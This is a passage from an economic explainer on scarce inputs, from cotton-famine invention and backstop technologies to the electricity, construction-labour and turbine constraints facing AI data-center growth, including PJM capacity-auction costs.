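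The quickest inventions were changes to existing machines. Patents for removing dirt during carding rose first, and the machine maker Dobson & Barlow took orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines during the war. Gins needed new designs, and patents for them did not peak until 1863–64. Dobson & Barlow, which had made no gins before the war, went through four designs in four years.

The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton fell at first, as expected when a poor substitute floods the market. It began to recover in October 1862, returned to its pre-war level in 1863, and stayed there or higher into the early 1870s, although Indian cotton remained unusually plentiful. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become more plentiful relative to American cotton, but inventors paid them little attention and their relative prices mostly stayed low. This contrast is good evidence that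 the new machines made Indian cotton more valuable to the mills.

Even so, invention did little to stretch the available cotton. By 1866–68, waste from Indian cotton had fallen to between 15.5 and 17.9 percent, so each pound yielded only 5 to 8 percent more yarn than in 1862. The mills mostly needed more cotton, and they got it from India and later from the American South again. The case shows that inventors can respond within a year or two, especially when a large machinery industry already exists and people expect the scarcity to last, as many in Britain did because they doubted that the South could grow as much cotton without slavery. It doesn't show what happens when no other source exists. Output also fell by up to half, even though one variety of cotton can replace another (with an estimated elasticity of substitution of about 2 or more) far more easily than machinery can replace energy.

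### A costlier substitute in unlimited supply

India could ease the shortage because it had land that could grow cotton. A substitute that anyone could produce in any quantity at a constant cost would end a shortage. Economists now call such a substitute a *backstop technology*, an idea that William Nordhaus made central to energy economics in *The Allocation of Energy Resources* (1973).

Suppose a scarce input sells for $50 a unit and a backstop costs $150. As demand grows, the price can rise to $150, above which buyers would switch to the backstop. At that price, the owners of the original source earn an extra $100 a unit in rent, and the sector keeps growing by using the backstop.

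A backstop can have a very large effect on growth. The next table adds one to the earlier example, in which machines double every year and the elasticity is 0.5. The backstop costs 3 or 20 times the original price of E, the scarce input, measured in the sector's own output.

| | No backstop | Backstop at 20 times the price | Backstop at 3 times the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until buyers start using it | never | 3.3 | 1.1 |
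| E's cost share in year 10 | 98% | 45% | 17% |
| Output in year 10 (start = 1) | 25 | 629 | 941 |
| Growth in year 10 | 12% | 100% | 100% |

A backstop removes the cap even if it is very expensive, unless it costs more than 100 times the original price of E, a level the price never reaches in this example. But if the backstop costs 20 times the original price, energy and similar costs take nearly half of the sector's output. That leaves much less to pay for machines, so the assumption that machines keep doubling becomes harder to believe.

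For a resource that runs out, such as oil, a backstop also affects the price long before anyone uses it. *The Allocation of Energy Resources in the Very Long Run* (Fouquet, 2015) explains that in Nordhaus's model the owner's royalty depends on the cost of the backstop, the interest rate and the date of the switch. If oil costs $10 to extract, the backstop costs $60 and the switch is 20 years away, the royalty at the switch will be $50. At 5 percent interest, that is worth about $19 today, so oil sells for about $29. If the switch is 50 years away, oil sells for about $14.

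Real substitutes seldom fully meet the definition of a backstop. Imported wood, for example, could have served as a backstop for English coal only until demand outgrew the foreign forests. Nordhaus chose nuclear power as his backstop, a choice Verbruggen calls unfounded. On-site generation could be a backstop for grid power if companies can get enough equipment to build it.

### Why a small cost share can mislead

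For small disruptions, *Hulten's theorem* gives a reason to rank inputs by how much buyers spend on them. In an efficient economy, a small fall in one industry's productivity reduces total output by the size of the fall times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4 percent of US GDP, so by this rule the same small fall in productivity at either would reduce total output by about the same amount.

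Baqaee and Farhi (2019) show in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that the rule holds only for small changes, unless all elasticities equal 1. Shoppers can replace Walmart with other stores, but few businesses can replace electricity. As electricity becomes scarce, spending on it rises, and each further loss does more damage than the one before.

Under the two-input formula, the difference can be large. Suppose an input initially accounts for 2 percent of costs and its supply falls by half. Output falls by 1.4 percent if the elasticity is 1, by 24 percent if it is 0.1, and by 46 percent if it is 0.02.

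Baqaee and Farhi apply their result to the oil shocks of the 1970s. The price of crude oil rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to a peak of $37 in 1980, and spending on it rose from 1.8 percent of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6 percent in 1979. By 1980 production was about 13 percent below its earlier trend. The original share implies a loss of 1.8 percent of 13 percent, or 0.23 percent of world output. The average of the shares before and after the shocks implies a loss of 0.61 percent, nearly three times as much. Averaging works only after the event, because it requires the later share.

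A loss of 0.61 percent is modest for such a famous crisis, but the world lost only some of its oil, and the estimate leaves out effects on investment and employment. In a new sector, machines might multiply many times while the scarce input barely grows, which would create a far wider gap than the 13 percent shortfall in oil.

The damage also depends on whether an economy can move workers into producing what is scarce. In a simple case from Baqaee and Farhi, consumers can't substitute at all between goods. The elasticity for the whole economy is also zero if workers are stuck in their industries, but it rises to one half if they can move freely, because the economy can then make more of the scarce good. Moving workers takes time, however, and adding other resources does little to raise oil production quickly.

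### When demand moves faster than supply

If a new sector's demand for an input doubles in one year and new supply takes five years to build, a high long-run elasticity is little help for the first five years. The sector can use up stocks, modify its equipment or outbid other users. But those users can't quickly change their equipment. Suppose the sector needs them to give up 5 percent of what they use. If they cut their use by 0.5 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, the price has to rise by about 11 percent. If they cut it by only 0.05 percent, which is closer to the short-run estimates for energy, the price has to nearly triple.

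A single doubling of demand would cause a painful but temporary shortage. But if demand doubled every year, suppliers who began building to meet the first doubling would finish when buyers wanted 32 times the original amount. To keep up, they would have to start building 31 times their existing capacity before most of the demand existed.

Suppliers might limit how much they are willing to expand. If they only ever commit to doubling their capacity over the next five years, it grows by 15 percent a year. If they commit to a tenfold increase, it grows by 58 percent a year. When the same increases are spread over 17 years, the lead time of a copper mine, the rates fall to 4 percent and 15 percent. A sector that could neither replace the input nor use less of it would slow to these rates, even with no physical limit on supply.

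Suppliers have good reasons for caution, because a power plant or mine that takes years to build has to earn most of its return after it opens, when the shortage that justified it may be over. By 1986 the real price of oil was back to its level before the crisis, which hurt those who had invested in expensive alternatives in 1980. Britain's imports of Indian cotton stayed high for some years after the American Civil War, but by the late 1870s India's share had returned to its pre-war level.

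## Electricity for data centers

Power companies are among the suppliers that have to build years ahead of demand. The AI company xAI opened a 140-megawatt data center in 122 days, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI (Ostrovsky, 2026). By contrast, the Champlain Hudson Power Express, a transmission line into New York, took 16 years to go from planning to operation, Utility Dive reports.

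### How much electricity AI uses

The world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, or 1.5 percent of all the electricity generated. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and a one-gigawatt power plant produces 8.76 TWh if it runs all year. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) uses estimates from the International Energy Agency (IEA) to separate data centers that mainly run AI from the rest:

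| | 2025 (TWh) | Projection for 2030 (TWh) | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centers | 155 | 465 | 25% |
| Other data centers | 330 | 480 | 8% |
| All data centers | 485 | 945 | 14% |

Data centers' electricity use grew 17 percent in 2025, and that of AI-focused data centers grew 50 percent, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. World electricity demand grew 3 percent, according to the agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. On these figures, data centers accounted for about 8 percent of the growth in world demand, and most of that came from AI.

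Electricity use rose this fast even though the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Newer tasks such as making videos can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer.

Data centers use about 5 percent of all electricity in the United States and more than a quarter in Virginia. AI-focused data centers use perhaps 2 percent of the US total. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* compares the main American estimates. The IEA expects US data centers to go from 183 TWh in 2024 to 426 TWh in 2030, growth of about 15 percent a year. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, uses lists of planned projects to estimate 383 to 793 TWh in 2030, growth of 13 to 27 percent a year. That would be 9 to 17 percent of US electricity, according to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026). Total US demand was roughly flat for a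 decade, but Bank of America's analysts expect it to grow 4.1 percent a year from 2026 through 2030.

Lists of planned projects can exaggerate future demand. The head of the power producer Vistra says speculative developers have inflated the queues for grid connections (Howland, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*, 2026). Goldman Sachs expects only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity to open in the next two years (Martucci, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, 2026).

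### How a new buyer raises other people's bills

In a wholesale electricity market, the most expensive plant running in a given hour sets the price for everyone, much as the worst land in use sets the price of corn in Ricardo's theory. Suppose customers use 100 units at $40 each, and a new data center needs 5 units that only a plant charging $60 per unit can supply. The price rises to $60. The data center pays $300, while the other customers pay an extra $2,000, which goes to the owners of cheaper plants as rent.

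Crowded power lines can also raise electricity prices. When a line is full, the grid operator has to run expensive plants near customers while cheaper plants farther away sit idle. According to Marcellus Drilling News' *Grid Congestion, Not Gas, Drove Biggest Slice of PJM Price Spike* (2026), congestion was the largest cause of the rise in energy prices in the first half of 2026 at PJM, the largest US grid operator, which serves 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. Sellers' market power is an unlikely explanation, because PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, judged the energy market competitive in *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026).

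Customers also pay for new lines and substations, because utilities recover those costs through rates that state regulators approve. The Next Web (2026) reports an estimate that households could pay for nearly half of $1.4 trillion in planned utility spending, though data centers are only one reason for it. According to Particle News' *Watchdog Says Data Centers Drove PJM Capacity Price Surge*, ratepayers are covering about $4.4 billion of transmission projects from 2024 that analysts link to data centers.

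### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM also pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. It forecasts the peak for a future year, adds a reserve, and buys that much capacity in an auction. Every plant that wins gets the same price per megawatt per day.

| Year of supply | Price per megawatt-day | Cost attributed to data centers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | no estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $9.3 billion |
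| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $6.3 billion |

The prices are from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The costs are the market monitor's estimates of how much less the auctions would have cost if PJM had left data centers out of its demand forecasts. They total $29.4 billion over the four auctions, or 46 percent of all capacity charges, according to Utility Dive. The 2025/26 estimate is from S&P Global (2026), and the 2026/27 figure is the total minus the estimates for the other three auctions.

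Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion cost for 2027/28 was for data centers that developers had not yet built.

A cap has limited prices in the last three auctions. It came from a settlement with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, who had sued PJM over rising costs. Without the cap, the July 2026 auction would have cleared at $554.72, according to Techstrong.it. At that price, the same capacity would have cost $28 billion instead of $16.4 billion. The cap also helps explain why the monitor's estimates have been falling, because data centers can't push the price above it.

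PJM (2026) says that the price cap and a matching floor apply to four auctions, so the one scheduled for December 2026 would be the last they cover. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* that the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM in November to postpone that auction.

High prices have so far attracted little new supply. The July price was 11 times the price for 2024/25, yet new plants and upgrades provided only 525 megawatts, less than 0.4 percent of the capacity PJM bought. PJM fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability target, which leaves it with a thinner reserve but does not make blackouts certain.

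This is weak evidence about how supply will respond in the long run, because the auction took place less than two years before the supply year begins, which is too little time to build most kinds of power plant. New Jersey's report adds that investors are wary because they can't predict data-center demand or PJM's future rules. The cap saves customers from paying even more rent to existing plants, but it also weakens the incentive to build new ones.

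Everyone who buys at the auction price shares the cost, whoever caused the increase. Utilities that own plants or have long-term contracts are less exposed. The monitor wants data centers to arrange their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts, so that other customers would not pay for plants that only data centers need. PJM has instead proposed a one-time "backstop" auction to fill the shortfall. PJM itself says its plan depends on states protecting their retail customers, according to *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026).

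Some analysts blame PJM more than data centers. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that errors in PJM's model of the grid cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Ostrovsky points out that prices rose much less in Texas, where data centers are also growing fast but prices depend less on forecasts. These explanations are partly compatible with the monitor's, since a forecast that includes many data centers that never open would raise prices even though those centers use no power.

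### When new demand lowers bills

A new customer can also reduce everyone else's bills by sharing the fixed costs. Suppose a utility spends $600 million a year on plants and lines, sells 10 TWh, and pays 4 cents per kilowatt-hour for fuel, so it has to charge 10 cents. If a data center buys another 2 TWh and the utility needs no new equipment, the price can fall to 9 cents. If serving the data center requires another $250 million a year in equipment, the price rises to about 11 cents. The price stays at 10 cents if the new equipment costs $120 million a year, which is 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the same as the existing equipment.

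The IEA also expects demand growth to lower prices where the grid has spare capacity and demand is steady, and to raise them where supply is tight. Data centers use power steadily, but they are built quickly, cluster in a few places, and often request larger connections than they first use. If a data center never uses the full capacity a utility built for it, the utility still has to recover the cost from its customers.

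A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which Ostrovsky summarizes, found that states with faster growth in electricity demand tended to have lower average retail prices. States with many data centers, including Virginia, often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. This is good evidence that data centers don't always raise bills, but low prices may have caused some of the demand growth, because developers prefer places with cheap power. The study also covers years when many utilities could still serve new customers with existing equipment. PJM's recent auctions are a better guide to what happens once spare capacity runs out.

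States can also make data centers pay for the equipment they need, whether or not the grid has spare capacity. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) similarly argues that higher household bills are not inevitable.

### What expensive power does to the cost of computation

A one-gigawatt data center costs about $10 billion to build and another $20 billion to fill with chips, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* and Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* If the building lasts 15 years, the chips last five, and investors want a 10 percent return, the chips cost $5.3 billion a year and the building $1.3 billion. Electricity costs $0.56 billion a year if the site runs at 80 percent of full power on average and pays $80 per megawatt-hour.

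| Price of power (per megawatt-hour) | Total cost per year | Electricity's share | Increase in the cost of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $7.2 billion | 8% | – |
| $160 | $7.7 billion | 15% | 8% |
| $400 | $9.4 billion | 30% | 31% |

The 8 percent share is a little above the 5.4 percent in Korinek and McKelvey's figures for 2025. The 8 percent would be lower if the total cost included staff and repairs, or if chips were more expensive.

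Even a fivefold increase in the price of power would probably not stop a sector whose spending on computing has been growing by 144 percent a year, but it could ruin an aluminum smelter or a household on a tight budget.

AI companies can outbid most other users for electricity. Bank of America's analysts cite research showing that a 10 percent rise in electricity prices reduces consumption by only 1 to 2 percent. For other American users to cut their use by 5 percent, the price would have to rise by roughly 30 to 60 percent. That cut would free enough power to more than triple AI's use, and the higher price would add only 2 to 5 percent to the cost of computation. The obstacle is political, as PJM's price cap shows. Governments step in when bills rise quickly, and regulators are unlikely to let prices rise far enough to push households off the grid.

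### What a year's wait costs

Waiting for power can cost an AI company far more than paying extra for it. Utilities estimate they are about two years behind the connection dates the largest cloud companies expect, according to Energy Central's *The 2026 Data Center Power Report* (2026). That figure comes from a survey by Bloom Energy, which sells on-site power systems and so benefits if customers worry about the grid.

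The one-gigawatt data center has to earn about $7.2 billion a year to break even. If electricity makes up 5.4 percent of what customers pay for computing, as it did in 2025, the site would earn about $10.4 billion. A year's delay therefore loses $7 billion to $10 billion in revenue, at least 12 times the site's normal annual electricity bill.

The actual loss depends on what the company has already bought. If it has not ordered the chips, it can spend the money elsewhere or buy better chips later, and it loses only the profit it would have made, about $3 billion at 2025 prices. If the building and chips are ready but idle, it still has to cover their cost, about $6.6 billion for the year. Avoiding that loss would justify paying an extra $250 per megawatt-hour for the next five years, raising the price to about four times the normal level.

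Waits slow the sector's long-run growth only if they keep getting longer. If every data center opens a year late, the sector reaches each size a year later but can still double as often. But if companies order enough to double capacity every year, and each year's orders wait six months longer than the previous year's, capacity doubles only every 18 months.

### Getting power sooner

Many developers plan to generate their own electricity, mostly from natural gas. They have announced 124 gigawatts of on-site gas plants for US data centers, according to BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), but only 56 percent of that has a target date. Bank of America counts only a little over 7.5 gigawatts of data-center projects with on-site generation under construction. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centers worldwide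 by 2030.

On-site plants need spare generators in case one fails. The IEA calculates that a data center has to install 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses. This raises the cost and requires more turbines, which manufacturers have largely sold out of through 2030. Some developers are using smaller gas engines instead. On-site plants can also cause serious local pollution. Nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in Memphis neighborhoods near an xAI data center after the company installed gas turbines.

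Companies could also connect sooner by agreeing to use less electricity when the grid is short of power. Most power plants and lines have spare capacity except during a few hours of high demand. Ostrovsky reports that if data centers cut their annual electricity use by 0.25 percent, all of it at peak times, the US grid could serve another 76 gigawatts of demand. That cut is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year. For the one-gigawatt site, the lost computing would be worth $18 million to $26 million a year, far less than the cost of waiting a year for a connection.

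Cutting back power use when the grid is short is hard in practice, or more data centers would already do it. Customers expect services to keep running, and a local line may be full even when the wider grid has power to spare. Batteries can cover a shortage of a few hours but would run out in a long cold spell. Data centers already need batteries because the power that AI servers draw can swing by more than half within a second. The IEA expects data centers to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. PJM is developing rules, called Connect and Manage, that would let large users connect early if they agree to cut back when necessary.

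Developers can also go where power is easier to get. The Bloom Energy survey projects that data centers in Texas will exceed 40 gigawatts by 2028, while connection delays reduce Northern Virginia's share of the industry. Ostrovsky expects companies to train large models across several sites joined by fiber-optic cable if no single location can supply enough power.

### Whether power will limit American AI

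In July 2026, Bank of America's analysts forecast that the United States would need more than 230 gigawatts of new generating capacity over five years and that regulated utilities would add only about 93, leaving a gap of more than 100 gigawatts through 2030. The forecast relies on the bank's own projections of AI chip sales, and demand would be lower if companies bought fewer chips than it projects.

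The gap also leaves out much of the likely supply, because independent power companies build plants and data centers can generate their own power. S&P Global expects more than 400 gigawatts of new US capacity through 2030, including about 80 gigawatts of gas. That figure is not directly comparable with Bank of America's, which counts only the capacity that grid operators can rely on at peak times. Much of S&P Global's total is solar and batteries, and solar supplied only 1 percent of the capacity in PJM's July auction.

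Epoch AI thinks power will probably not stop American AI from growing. US generation stayed flat for decades because demand was flat, so its slow past growth is weak evidence of how fast it could grow. Companies that can afford the chips can also afford expensive electricity, and they have several ways to get it, including gas turbines, solar power and flexible use. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists a 2025 newsletter by Anson Ho and colleagues subtitled "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think."

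The best argument against this view is that suppliers can't deliver some equipment and grid connections in time, however much buyers offer to pay. BloombergNEF estimates that expected chip sales would justify adding 207 gigawatts of US data centers between 2023 and 2033, but that energy constraints will keep 63 gigawatts of this, about 30 percent, from being built. It also estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 gigawatts of new data-center demand in a year. If that remained the limit, grid-connected capacity could grow by 20 percent in a year from 50 gigawatts, but by only 5 percent from 200 gigawatts.

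Much of the problem is getting power to where it is needed. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* argues that delivery matters far more than the choice between gas, nuclear and solar. This weakens Epoch AI's argument, because a large national supply is of little use to a data center that has to wait years for a new power line.

BloombergNEF still expects US data centers to grow to 118 gigawatts by 2030 and 194 gigawatts by 2035. The 2030 figure is 52 percent higher than its December 2025 forecast. Growth from 2030 to 2035 would average about 10 percent a year, a severe slowdown for AI. Forecasts for 2030 differ by about 100 gigawatts, according to Utility Dive, so none is precise enough to settle the dispute. The evidence suggests that until about 2030, power shortages will make AI more expensive and delay many projects, but not cap its growth.

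The risk of a cap is greater in the 2030s because AI would then be a much larger customer. Ostrovsky calculates that US AI data centers could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If they ran constantly, they would use around a fifth as much electricity as the whole country uses today. Two more yearly doublings would raise their use to more than four-fifths. AI companies could then no longer get enough electricity by outbidding other users, so their growth would depend on how fast the country could build new supply.

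Suppose AI's electricity supply grew only 4.1 percent a year, the rate Bank of America expects for total US electricity demand. The energy efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by about 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, raw computation could still grow by about 46 percent a year. If efficiency improved by only 10 percent a year, computation would grow by about 15 percent.

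## Construction workers and power equipment

Builders of new power supply compete with data-center developers for electricians and equipment. A shortage of either could slow AI's growth even where fuel is plentiful. Economists studying the oil and gas booms of the 1970s worked out how a boom affects other employers.

### How a boom raises other people's costs

*Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (Corden and Neary, 1982) explains the "Dutch disease", in which a boom in one industry, such as natural gas in the Netherlands, shrinks others. The paper's model has three industries: energy, manufacturing and services. Energy and manufactured goods sell at world prices, which a small country can't influence. Services such as haircuts sell only locally, so their prices depend on local supply and demand.

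When better technology makes energy workers more productive, energy companies can pay more, and workers leave other industries until pay is equal everywhere. Corden and Neary call this the *resource movement effect*. Manufacturers have to match the higher pay but can't raise their prices, so they produce less. Barbers can raise their prices, and they do because they could earn more in the gas industry, even though they cut no more hair per hour than before.

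The boom also makes people richer, and they spend some of the money on services. This *spending effect* pushes service prices up further and draws more workers out of manufacturing. The country may produce more services or fewer, depending on which effect is stronger. Real wages can fall if workers spend much of their pay on services.

These results describe the short run, when only workers can change industries. Once capital can move too, the resource movement effect can make manufacturing grow if manufacturing uses more capital per worker than services do.

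### Wiring a house in Abilene

Homebuilding resembles services in this model, because a town can't import finished houses. Suppose a town has 1,000 electricians earning $20 an hour, and a data center needs 300 of them. If other builders employ about 0.5 percent fewer electricians for each 1 percent rise in pay, pay has to rise to about $41 before they let 300 go. If half of the 300 come from other towns, pay rises only to $28.

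Homebuilders have to pay electricians more even though the electricians work no faster. If wiring a house takes 150 hours, a raise from $20 to $35 an hour adds $2,250, less than 1 percent of the cost of a $300,000 house. If the builder has to wait two extra months for an electrician, interest at 8 percent on a $200,000 construction loan adds a similar amount, about $2,700.

The Texas Tribune reported in April 2026 that Scotty Wristen, who owns an electrical firm in Abilene, paid $20 an hour and had lost five workers to data centers paying $35, plus overtime and a daily allowance. Gene Lantrip, a local builder, said the data center paid double what his subcontractors could, and that houses were taking two months longer to finish. Data-center workers were also looking for homes in the town, which is an example of the spending effect.

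Wristen also claimed that data centers pay at least triple. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) traces the claim to a CNBC report of November 28, 2026. In April the hourly rate was only 75 percent higher. But a 60-hour week at $35, with time and a half after 40 hours, pays $2,450, about three times the $800 for a 40-hour week at $20. Triple is therefore believable for weekly pay, but not for the hourly rate unless it rose a great deal after April. Nationally, data-center construction jobs pay up to 30 percent more than typical construction jobs, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by ITIF (2026).

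### How severe the national shortage is

The Associated Builders and Contractors, which represents employers, estimates that the United States needs 349,000 more construction workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027. The 2026 figure, often quoted in stories about data centers, covers all construction, and most of it comes from retirements. The association's model assumes that every extra $1 billion of construction spending requires about 3,450 jobs. This fixed ratio doesn't account for higher pay, which would attract some workers and discourage some building.

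The engineering firm Burns & McDonnell cites a forecast deficit of 107,000 electricians in 2027. That would be about 14 percent of the roughly 750,000 American electricians counted by the contractors' association IEC (2026), although Burns & McDonnell describes the deficit as larger than the total labor pool.

Official data show workers moving toward data centers and similar projects. *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in the year to November 2026, contractors who work on houses lost 27,800 jobs, while those who work on data centers, factories and offices gained 80,600. Pay has followed the same pattern. The first two comparisons below come from the accounting firm KPMG's analysis of federal data, the third from the consultancy Oxford Economics, and the last from Burns & McDonnell, which cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

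| Pay growth | Work closer to data centers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical contractors, year to early 2026 | 6.7% (nonresidential) | 2.6% (residential) |
| Electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists, yearly, early 2024 to early 2026 | nearly 7% (12 states with most data-center construction) | about 4% (all US industries) |
| Commercial relative to industrial building wages, since late 2021 | 8.8% (10 states with most data-center spending) | 3.6% (other states) |
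| Hourly pay, latest year | 5.2% (all construction) | 3.2% (whole private sector) |

These wage increases are smaller than a severe national shortage would cause. Two years of 7 percent growth, compared with 4 percent for other workers, raise wages in the trades by about 6 percent relative to other wages. By the rule in the Abilene example, a 6 percent rise would lead other builders to give up about 3 percent of their electricians.

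However, wages can understate a shortage. Union contracts often fix wages for several years, and new apprentices lower the average. KPMG also studied American counties where immigration enforcement reduced the construction workforce between 2008 and 2013. New home prices there rose 12 to 17 percent within three years, but construction wages did not rise.

Data center builders have also been hiring while other construction was weak. KPMG's *Power overtakes manufacturing* (2026) reports that construction spending in June 2026 was 3.2 percent lower than a year earlier, while construction input prices were 7.1 percent higher. Together, these figures imply that the volume of building fell by about a tenth. Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, blames the housing slump mainly on mortgage rates and on house prices that are high relative to incomes.

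Some crowding out is still likely. According to Once (2026), in *Data center construction is draining homebuilders' skilled workforce*, Oxford Economics found that up to 45,000 more people would be building homes if homebuilding employment in the ten states with the most data-center spending had followed the trend in the rest of the country. It calls its wage comparison "suggestive rather than statistically conclusive." In September 47 percent of homebuilders reported labor shortages, a larger share than in the boom of 2004–6, when they were starting about a third more homes a year. That figure comes from a builders' association, but the housing slump does not easily explain it, since a slump should have made workers easier to find.

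### Where more electricians could come from

The quickest way to get more work from the same electricians is to lengthen their week. Going from 40 hours to 60 raises their output by 50 percent, minus whatever they lose by working more slowly when tired. Hsu (2026), in *Union electricians welcome data center boom*, reports plenty of overtime. Developers also pay for travel, meals and housing to bring workers from other regions.

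Licensing slows electricians' moves between states because each state sets its own rules. Since November 2025, Texas has made it easier for electricians licensed in Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to work in the state. This helps Texas but doesn't increase the total number of electricians in the country.

Training adds workers, but slowly. Texas requires 8,000 hours of supervised work for a journeyman's license, or about four years at 40 hours a week. Apprentices become useful much sooner. Wristen hires teenagers straight from high school and says their mistakes lose him time and money for four or five months. But the country loses roughly 20,000 electricians a year, so growing the workforce by 5 percent annually would take about 57,000 newcomers a year. Fortune (2026) reports that the immigration crackdown has also cut off much of a traditional source of construction workers.

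A one-gigawatt site might need about 5,000 workers on average over two years, and perhaps 7,500 at the peak. This rough estimate assumes that a quarter of the $10 billion building cost pays for on-site labor, at $100 an hour including benefits and travel. That covers 25 million hours, or 10,000 worker-years at 50 hours a week. If 40 percent of the workers are electricians, the site needs 3,000 of them at its peak, about 4 percent of the 71,000 in Texas.

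The Associated Builders and Contractors' ratio would give an average of about 17,000 jobs instead of 5,000, but that ratio is probably too high for a data center, where much of the money buys equipment.

On the lower estimate, opening 10 gigawatts of data centers a year would occupy about 40,000 electricians, or 5 percent of those in the country. If the amount opened each year doubled annually for three years, that share would rise to 43 percent. Data center builders could hire the first 5 percent away from other builders fairly cheaply, as they seem to have been doing. Reaching 43 percent would require training far more electricians or finding ways to build with fewer.

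### Turbines and transformers

A power transformer changes the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances at high voltage and enter a building at a lower one. Large transformers are mostly custom-built. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that buyers were waiting an average of 128 weeks for one, and that prices had risen 77 percent since 2019.

Gas turbines are at least as scarce and are already largely sold out through 2030. GE Vernova, one of the three companies that make most of the world's large turbines, said in late 2025 that it planned to reach 20 gigawatts a year by mid-2026 and 24 gigawatts by mid-2028, which is growth of about 10 percent a year. At the time, developers reported that new gas plants cost more than $2,000 per kilowatt, about double the level of a few years before. Even so, a one-gigawatt plant at that price adds only $2 billion to the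 $30 billion cost of the data center and its chips.

The wait depends on how orders compare with output. A manufacturer with 80 gigawatts of orders that makes 20 a year has a four-year queue. If it receives 30 gigawatts of new orders each year, the queue grows by six months every year. Higher prices shorten the queue only if they lead some buyers to drop out or the manufacturer to expand.

### Why manufacturers hesitate to expand

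Suppose a new turbine factory costs $1 billion, takes three years to build, and then earns $200 million a year for as long as the boom lasts. If the boom lasts ten years from the start of construction, the factory earns $1.4 billion, a gain of $400 million. If it ends after five, the factory earns only $400 million and the owner loses $600 million. Ignoring interest, the factory is worth building only if the owner thinks the longer boom is at least 60 percent likely.

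Turbine makers have reason to worry that the boom in demand will be short. American construction of gas plants peaked in 2002 and had fallen by more than three-quarters by 2006. Manufacturers also profit from scarcity. If a company making 20 gigawatts a year adds 5 more and this lowers the price by 10 percent, its revenue rises by 12.5 percent instead of 25.

AI companies' own investment is the best evidence of how uncertain demand is. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that total capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure equals 2.4 percent of US GDP, although some of the money goes abroad and not all of it is for AI. Goldman Sachs estimates AI investment at about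 $600 billion, or 2 percent of GDP, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026).

Wachter and Wachter divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else, and ask how much more productive AI must have become to justify the five companies' spending. Before the boom, the companies spent $155 billion a year. If that only replaced equipment that wears out at 25 percent a year, they owned about $620 billion worth of equipment. They are now on course to invest $2,452 billion over 2024–27. For that investment to pay off, productivity in the AI sector must have risen about 2.7-fold.

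The model then gives 2029 and 2030 a 50 percent chance each of another jump of the same size:

| Further jumps | Probability | AI investment per year afterward | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | $441 billion | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | $1,186 billion | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | $3,192 billion | 58% | 39% |

If a turbine maker believed this table, it would see a one-in-four chance that AI investment falls 60 percent from its 2027 level and the same chance that investment nearly triples. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent figure to represent maximum uncertainty, not as a forecast. They also acknowledge that the companies may be overinvesting because they are too optimistic or because each expects to win customers that only one of them can have.

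AI companies could take over much of the manufacturers' risk. In the factory example, a guarantee of $600 million would cover the owner's whole loss, while a year's delay at a single one-gigawatt site costs $7 billion to $10 billion in revenue. A single buyer might still hesitate to pay for a factory that also supplies its rivals. The guarantee would also have to cover the firms that supply the factory's castings and special steel, because they face the same risk.

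The model is much less useful for judging how the boom affects the rest of the economy. Wachter and Wachter hold output outside AI constant and assume that wages and financing adjust without friction, so AI can't crowd out homebuilding in their scenarios. They assume the money comes from investors around the world, who can't also provide the electricians needed in Texas. After two more jumps, AI investment would exceed half of current US private fixed investment, and other builders would very likely be affected.

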